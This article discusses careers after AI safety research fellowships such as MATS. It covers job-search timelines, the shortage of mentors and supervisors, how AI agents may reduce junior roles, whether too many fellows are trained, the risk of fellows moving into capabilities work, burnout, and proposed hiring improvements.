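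People can return to AI safety after other work. Robi Rahman spent three years earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income), then used a grant from Coefficient Giving for four months of part-time study and internships. After that he worked as a data scientist at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and he now works on AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. However, he wasn't returning after a fellowship, and a funder's success stories leave out people who meant to return but never did.

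Leaving because the money has run out is different from leaving with a skill to learn and a rough date for applying again, even if the job is the same. Someone who takes the first offer may get a job that teaches them little of use and leaves them too busy to finish their paper. One respondent to the 2024 survey was a postdoc working on other subjects who thought about alignment in their spare time. The respondent who had spent years applying for safety jobs had begun to doubt that they would make much difference in one.

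Capabilities work can also teach useful skills, and MATS welcomes capabilities researchers who want to switch to safety through its Residency. But a fellow who does it may spend years helping to advance the technology they were worried about. A high salary and company shares can also make the job harder to leave. A fellow who sees it as temporary should first compare it with ordinary engineering jobs, since many of those would teach the same skills without advancing AI capabilities.

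Other people leave because they prefer another cause or no longer enjoy the work. That can be a good decision, and a fellowship is a fairly quick way to reach it.

### A plan for six months of extension funding

Suppose a fellow from the Autumn 2026 program starts a six-month extension on 18 December 2026 and wants a research job. The extension ends on 18 June 2027, but most of the useful deadlines fall well before that.

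| Date | What the fellow does | When to expect an answer |
|---|---|---|
| mid-December 2026 | applies for PhDs, if referees are ready | by April, for an autumn start |
| January to March 2027 | publishes the paper, gets the mentor's reference and applies for jobs | varies; allow three months |
| by 22 February | applies to Lightcone Commons | by 22 April, with payment by 22 June |
| mid-February to mid-March | applies for a second fellowship starting in early July | varies by program |
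| by 1 April | applies to Coefficient Giving | mid-May |
| 1 May | with no offer yet, applies to BlueDot and for ordinary engineering jobs | mid-May for the grant |

The Lightcone Commons dates depend on it keeping to a round every three months. Its November deadline has passed, so an application sent in December would get an answer no sooner than one sent in February, when the paper may be ready. The fellowship dates are based on when MATS closed applications for earlier programs, which was 19 weeks before the start for January 2027 and 16 weeks before for Autumn 2026. The next Residency window opens in March 2027. If it follows the last one's timetable, final offers will come in early July, after the extension has ended.

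Applying to both Coefficient Giving and BlueDot carries little risk, but the fellow should tell each funder about the other applications. Coefficient Giving may turn down someone who already has equivalent support, and BlueDot will want any remaining money back if the fellow gets a full-time job.

If replies to applications come late, a fellow can live on savings after the extension ends. MATS pays for housing during the extension, so the fellow might save $2,500 of the $7,680 monthly stipend, depending on tax, or $15,000 by June. If living costs, including rent, are then $5,000 a month, the money would last until mid-September, about when a PhD would begin. A fellow whose J-1 visa ends with the extension would have to leave the United States by about 18 July regardless of savings, so they should also apply for jobs in a country where they can already work.

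The fallback in this plan is the engineering job. A second fellowship is too uncertain, since programs like Pivotal reject nearly all applicants. A fellow who starts the job search on 1 May has about four and a half months before their savings run out, so they can turn down a job that teaches nothing useful. If the fellow takes an engineering job, the end of Anthropic's 12-month wait is a natural date to try again.

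## Why do capable fellows fail to find a place, and are the programs at fault?

A fellow can plan the job search well, publish a good paper and still get no offers. The main reason seems to be a shortage of people to supervise new researchers. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed and the skills candidates lacked. The interviewees came from labs, non-profits, companies, think tanks and public bodies, and the interviews were mostly about technical safety.

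A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the supervision suffers. Once an organisation reaches that limit, it gains little from hiring another junior, even if a funder will pay the salary. It looks instead for people who can choose their own research questions and work with little help from the start, which few can do after three months in the field.

The same shortage affects how organisations judge candidates. A hire who needs more help than expected takes time from everyone else, so managers want to be sure of a candidate. The interviewees gave most weight to having worked with the person or to a strong reference from a trusted colleague, and less to credentials, interviews and even publications. Two equally able fellows can therefore fare very differently if only one had a mentor whom hiring managers know.

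MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions. One staff member did all the interviews and wrote up the results. MATS also stands to benefit from these results, because a fellowship provides the kind of long observation that the interviewees valued. The explanation does not fit every employer either. Some larger organisations clearly had the capacity to take on more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them.

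### Two kinds of safety job at the labs

At frontier labs, researchers test new safety ideas and implementation engineers build those ideas into products. Suppose a researcher finds a training method that makes a model refuse more dangerous requests. An implementation engineer has to apply it to the next model without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to MATS, nobody can study this work outside a frontier lab, and it takes engineering skills that usually come from years in industry. Labs mostly fill these roles with engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems.

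Former fellows therefore compete mainly for the research roles, where a specialty such as testing language models helps. A lab can advertise many safety jobs but few that a fellow could get. Anthropic's fellows have a better chance than most because its researchers have already worked with them.

### How many fellows, and how many jobs?

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. She doesn't show how she reached this estimate, and she had been in the field for only four months. MATS takes a little over 300 fellows a year, so most of the total would have to come from other programs. The number of different people is lower than the total, since about a fifth of the fellows in Clay's LinkedIn data had done more than one fellowship.

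There is no count of vacancies to compare with the number of fellows, and Żurek couldn't find a good post-2023 estimate of how many people work in the field. Without those numbers, nobody can say how many fellows compete for each job. Some fellows aren't competing, because they return to a degree program or job they were already in.

Even the fellowships are hard to get into. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to data Żurek had not yet published. Yet many admit fewer people than they have room for. Some receive thousands of applications per cohort, which leaves reviewers little time for each one, and even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well. Employers have the same difficulty. If twenty applicants could do a job well, nineteen won't get it, and luck may play a large part in who does.

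### What AI is doing to junior jobs

Some teams at frontier labs told MATS that AI had "completely changed" how they worked within three years. They were starting to use AI agents that build whole software features on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents because they could spot and correct bad designs. Junior engineers often accepted what the agents wrote, and someone had to rewrite it later. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years.

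MATS sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing line of research, Connectors create new lines of research, and Amplifiers manage and support other people's work. In late 2025, organisations mostly wanted Iterators, but a majority of the technical ones expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. Labs admitted that AI would largely replace the Iterator's skills, and were already looking for Iterators with exceptional research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. This is awkward for fellowships, because fellows who spend three months on a mentor's project mainly practise being Iterators.

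These are managers' forecasts and could be wrong. When a reader asked how well the previous report, from 2024, had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked. But AI agents have improved a great deal since the interviews, so the early end of the two-to-five-year range now looks more likely than the late end.

A more pessimistic forecast appeared in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a Coefficient Giving grantmaker's argument for putting more people into recruiting and training others. One commenter guessed that about half of those who start in AI safety in the next year will never catch up with frontier AI systems at research. Another replied that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and that smart newcomers will use these systems to improve themselves. The first commenter answered that mentors won't benefit from working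 with people who can't contribute to research, so those people will get fewer chances of any kind.

That answer is the most worrying part of the exchange because, if it is right, the supervision shortage would get worse. Mentors have usually had fellows run experiments for them in return for their time. If an agent can run the experiments, mentors have less reason to take on a beginner. But AI could also answer the routine questions that now take up mentors' time, so each mentor could supervise more people. Fellows would still need someone to tell them whether their project was worth doing, and interviewees described research taste as one of the hardest skills to teach.

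### Are there too many fellows?

In 2023, people were already accusing the programs of producing more researchers than there were jobs. That May, Kidd replied for MATS that alumni had started three teams or organisations that could hire others, including Apollo Research, and that he expected more employers and funders to enter the field. He also argued that two months was sometimes too short to identify a promising researcher, which was why MATS had an extension. He still counted alumni who went back to academia or industry as successes if they did more safety-relevant work there or gained skills for a later safety job.

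Kidd was right that alumni would found more organisations, but this can solve only part of the problem, because most fellows still depend on existing employers. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded a start-up that is still active. If each start-up had two alumni founders, it would have to hire 18 other alumni to employ the rest. His last point is less convincing, because almost any career in or near machine learning builds skills that might be useful later, so almost any program would count as a success by that standard.

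Others accepted that there were too few places but wanted more organisations, not fewer fellows. In 2023, the founder of a new safety organisation, who was hiring for it, guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as places. The low figure was for people who could contribute within a month, and the high one for those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. *AI safety undervalues founders* blames grantmakers for some of the shortage, because they sometimes deliberately held back the growth of young organisations. An influential 2022 memo had warned that rapid growth would dilute the field's quality. Frontier AI companies went on to grow two- or threefold a year.

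New organisations would need supervisors, and at first they would probably hire them from existing organisations. Supporters of starting more organisations reply that people learn to supervise by doing it, and that some newcomers have managed teams in other industries. They have a point, since staff get little practice at supervising if their organisation hires only people who need no supervision. But a badly supervised junior may learn little, and the field has no good data on how often that happens.

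The programs are not responsible for how many people other organisations hire, but they do decide how many fellows to admit and what to tell them about their chances. MATS doesn't pay its mentors and regards them, rather than the fellows, as its main client. A mentor gets three months of research help whether or not the fellow finds a job afterwards, so a program can keep its mentors happy while admitting more people than employers will hire.

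### Other staff are scarcer than researchers

A related criticism is that the programs train the wrong people. Żurek found that operations jobs, such as running an organisation's finances, hiring and events, are among the hardest to fill. A good head of operations can make it possible to hire several researchers. Security skills are scarce too, and AI labs asked for them in nearly half of their vacancies listed by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Research managers are also hard to find, and they don't need to be great researchers. But most fellowships select for research ability, so people with other strengths struggle to get the experience in the field that employers want.

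*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* goes further, arguing that many recent hires at safety organisations could do more good by founding or joining programs that recruit and train others. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he didn't know how many of them had the ability, but that those who did should seriously consider it. The author's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, largely to such programs, so it has a stake in the argument.

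People already working in the field may also fear that they couldn't return if a new project failed. One commenter suggested that the funder insure people it had encouraged to try, by promising $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years to any who then couldn't find a decent job. The commenter expected few people to need the money for long. A funder could easily test that expectation by offering the insurance to a handful of people.

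Operations jobs aren't necessarily easier for fellows to get than research jobs. Many general jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom the employer considers good enough. As in research, experienced people are scarce, especially those who also know about AI safety. Some programs have begun to respond. Żurek, for example, spent six months in Astra's track for people who build up the field.

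### Short posts and burnout

A fellow may go from a three-month program to a six-month extension and then to a short grant, applying again each time. A commenter on one of the field's forums has called this a "gig economy" and compared it to academia, where researchers often hold a series of temporary posts, though those tend to last a year or more. The comparison is plausible but untested, because nobody has published how many people in AI safety have permanent jobs. The retention figures don't help, because someone on a third temporary post still counts as working in the field.

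Short-term jobs have advantages for people who are unsure whether research suits them, but they are much harder on someone with children, no savings or a visa that depends on the job. A program that admits only people who can live with such insecure work will lose some good researchers, and its placement rate won't reflect that loss.

Placement rates also leave out burnout and jobs that fit badly. A former fellow who finds a safety job and leaves exhausted after six months may still count as a success. In a survey of about 80 people, 59% reported burnout, 68% had trouble switching off from work and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. These people chose to respond, and some worked on animal welfare or other causes, so the figures don't show how common burnout is among former fellows. They also don't show that fellowships cause it. Early-career academics report similar problems, which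 suggests that job insecurity and long hours may matter as much as the subject of the work. Programs could learn more by asking alumni, six and eighteen months into a job, whether they are still there and want to stay.

### When fellows go into capabilities work

The most serious charge against safety programs is that they help build the technology whose risks they are meant to reduce. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* answered it with hypothetical numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 500 people to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter thought it far too pessimistic to assume that half of the fellows would go into capabilities, but even then safety's share of researchers would grow.

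The arithmetic is right, but the test is very easy to pass. If the program sent 900 people into capabilities and only 100 into safety, the ratio would still fall slightly, to 9.9:1, though few people would call that a good safety program.

The argument's result also depends on the assumption that none of the 1,000 people would have worked in AI without the program.

| What the 1,000 people would have done otherwise | Ratio without the program | Ratio with it |
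|---|---|---|
| all worked outside AI | 10:1 | 7:1 |
| all done capabilities work | 11:1 | 7:1 |
| 500 done the same safety work, 500 worked outside AI | 6.7:1 | 7:1 |

In the last case the program makes the ratio worse, because the fellows who go into safety would have done so without it. In 2023, Kidd thought most MATS fellows would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway, which is closer to the second case. Nobody can check this, because there is no comparison group.

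Looking only at the ratio also ignores how fast capabilities advance. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, 5% more capabilities researchers would make a system due in ten years arrive almost six months sooner. Having more safety researchers might make up for that, but new laws and institutions take time however many researchers there are. Some safety research also makes models more reliable and therefore more useful, which can speed up their development.

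Kidd argued in 2023 that adding one typical MATS fellow to safety was worth adding 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, partly because most of the latter did "pointless stuff like image generation". A former fellow who joins a frontier lab's main training team is not a typical capabilities researcher in that sense. In the 2026 discussion, MATS raised the figure to about 100, though it called 10 reasonable. It gave no calculation for either figure.

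According to the same reply, eight MATS alumni work in safety for every one who works in capabilities. If 75 to 80% of alumni work in safety, then 9 to 10% work in capabilities. That is much higher than the 1.4% in the 2024 survey, although the two figures may be based on different definitions. The ratio is still favourable, since the harm would outweigh the good only if the average alum in capabilities did more than eight times as much harm as the average alum in safety did good.

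The averages could hide a few very harmful cases. Another commenter argued that earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that counting these labs would probably make those efforts harmful overall. The post's author replied that anyone who counts the labs should also count the wider movement to prevent catastrophe, but that comparison depends on what would have happened without the movement, which nobody knows. The author also argued that so much money now goes into AI that today's programs can speed it up only a little, which is fairly persuasive for a program that trains 100 people at a time.

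### Proposed repairs

Interviewees told MATS that ordinary academic references were of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They wanted each fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from the mentor of qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. The marks mentors gave in spring 2024 averaged 8.1 out of 10, and employers would learn little from the evaluations if most marks were that high. Mentors would have to be willing to give low marks, and in such a small field a low mark could harm a fellow's prospects for years.

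Some organisations wanted to watch candidates for longer, because three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. The MATS extension already allows this, and its looser supervision makes it a better test of independence. Other organisations wanted four-week work trials, which could screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce little research. An employer could learn from a trial that short whether someone works well with the team, but not whether they can run a project alone. Anthropic's fellowship, which has led to jobs there for many of its fellows, is the closest thing to a large-scale test of hiring people after observing their work.

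MATS's report recommends preparing fellows for engineering jobs by letting them practise on large shared codebases, where they would need to understand other people's code and coordinate changes. For policy jobs, it recommends placements in government offices or think tanks. MATS also proposed career coaching after its 2024 follow-up. Coaching is easier to provide, but MATS does not seem to have published later results showing whether more fellows now find jobs.

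Programs and employers could also share the names of good candidates they had no room for. Żurek suggests a common database, or letting people who narrowly miss a place at one program go straight to interviews at another. Some programs already recommend rejected applicants to each other, and application forms often ask for permission to share data. Writing better rejection letters would be simpler. *how to properly reject ai safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, offers two templates that direct people to other programs and ways to improve.

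Shared lists would save time and help some unlucky fellows, but they wouldn't create jobs. They could also spread mistakes if several employers relied on the same poor assessment. Research managers could do more about the underlying shortage. If a safety organisation gave them part of the supervision, as MATS does, it could take on more juniors without adding senior researchers, provided it could find the managers.
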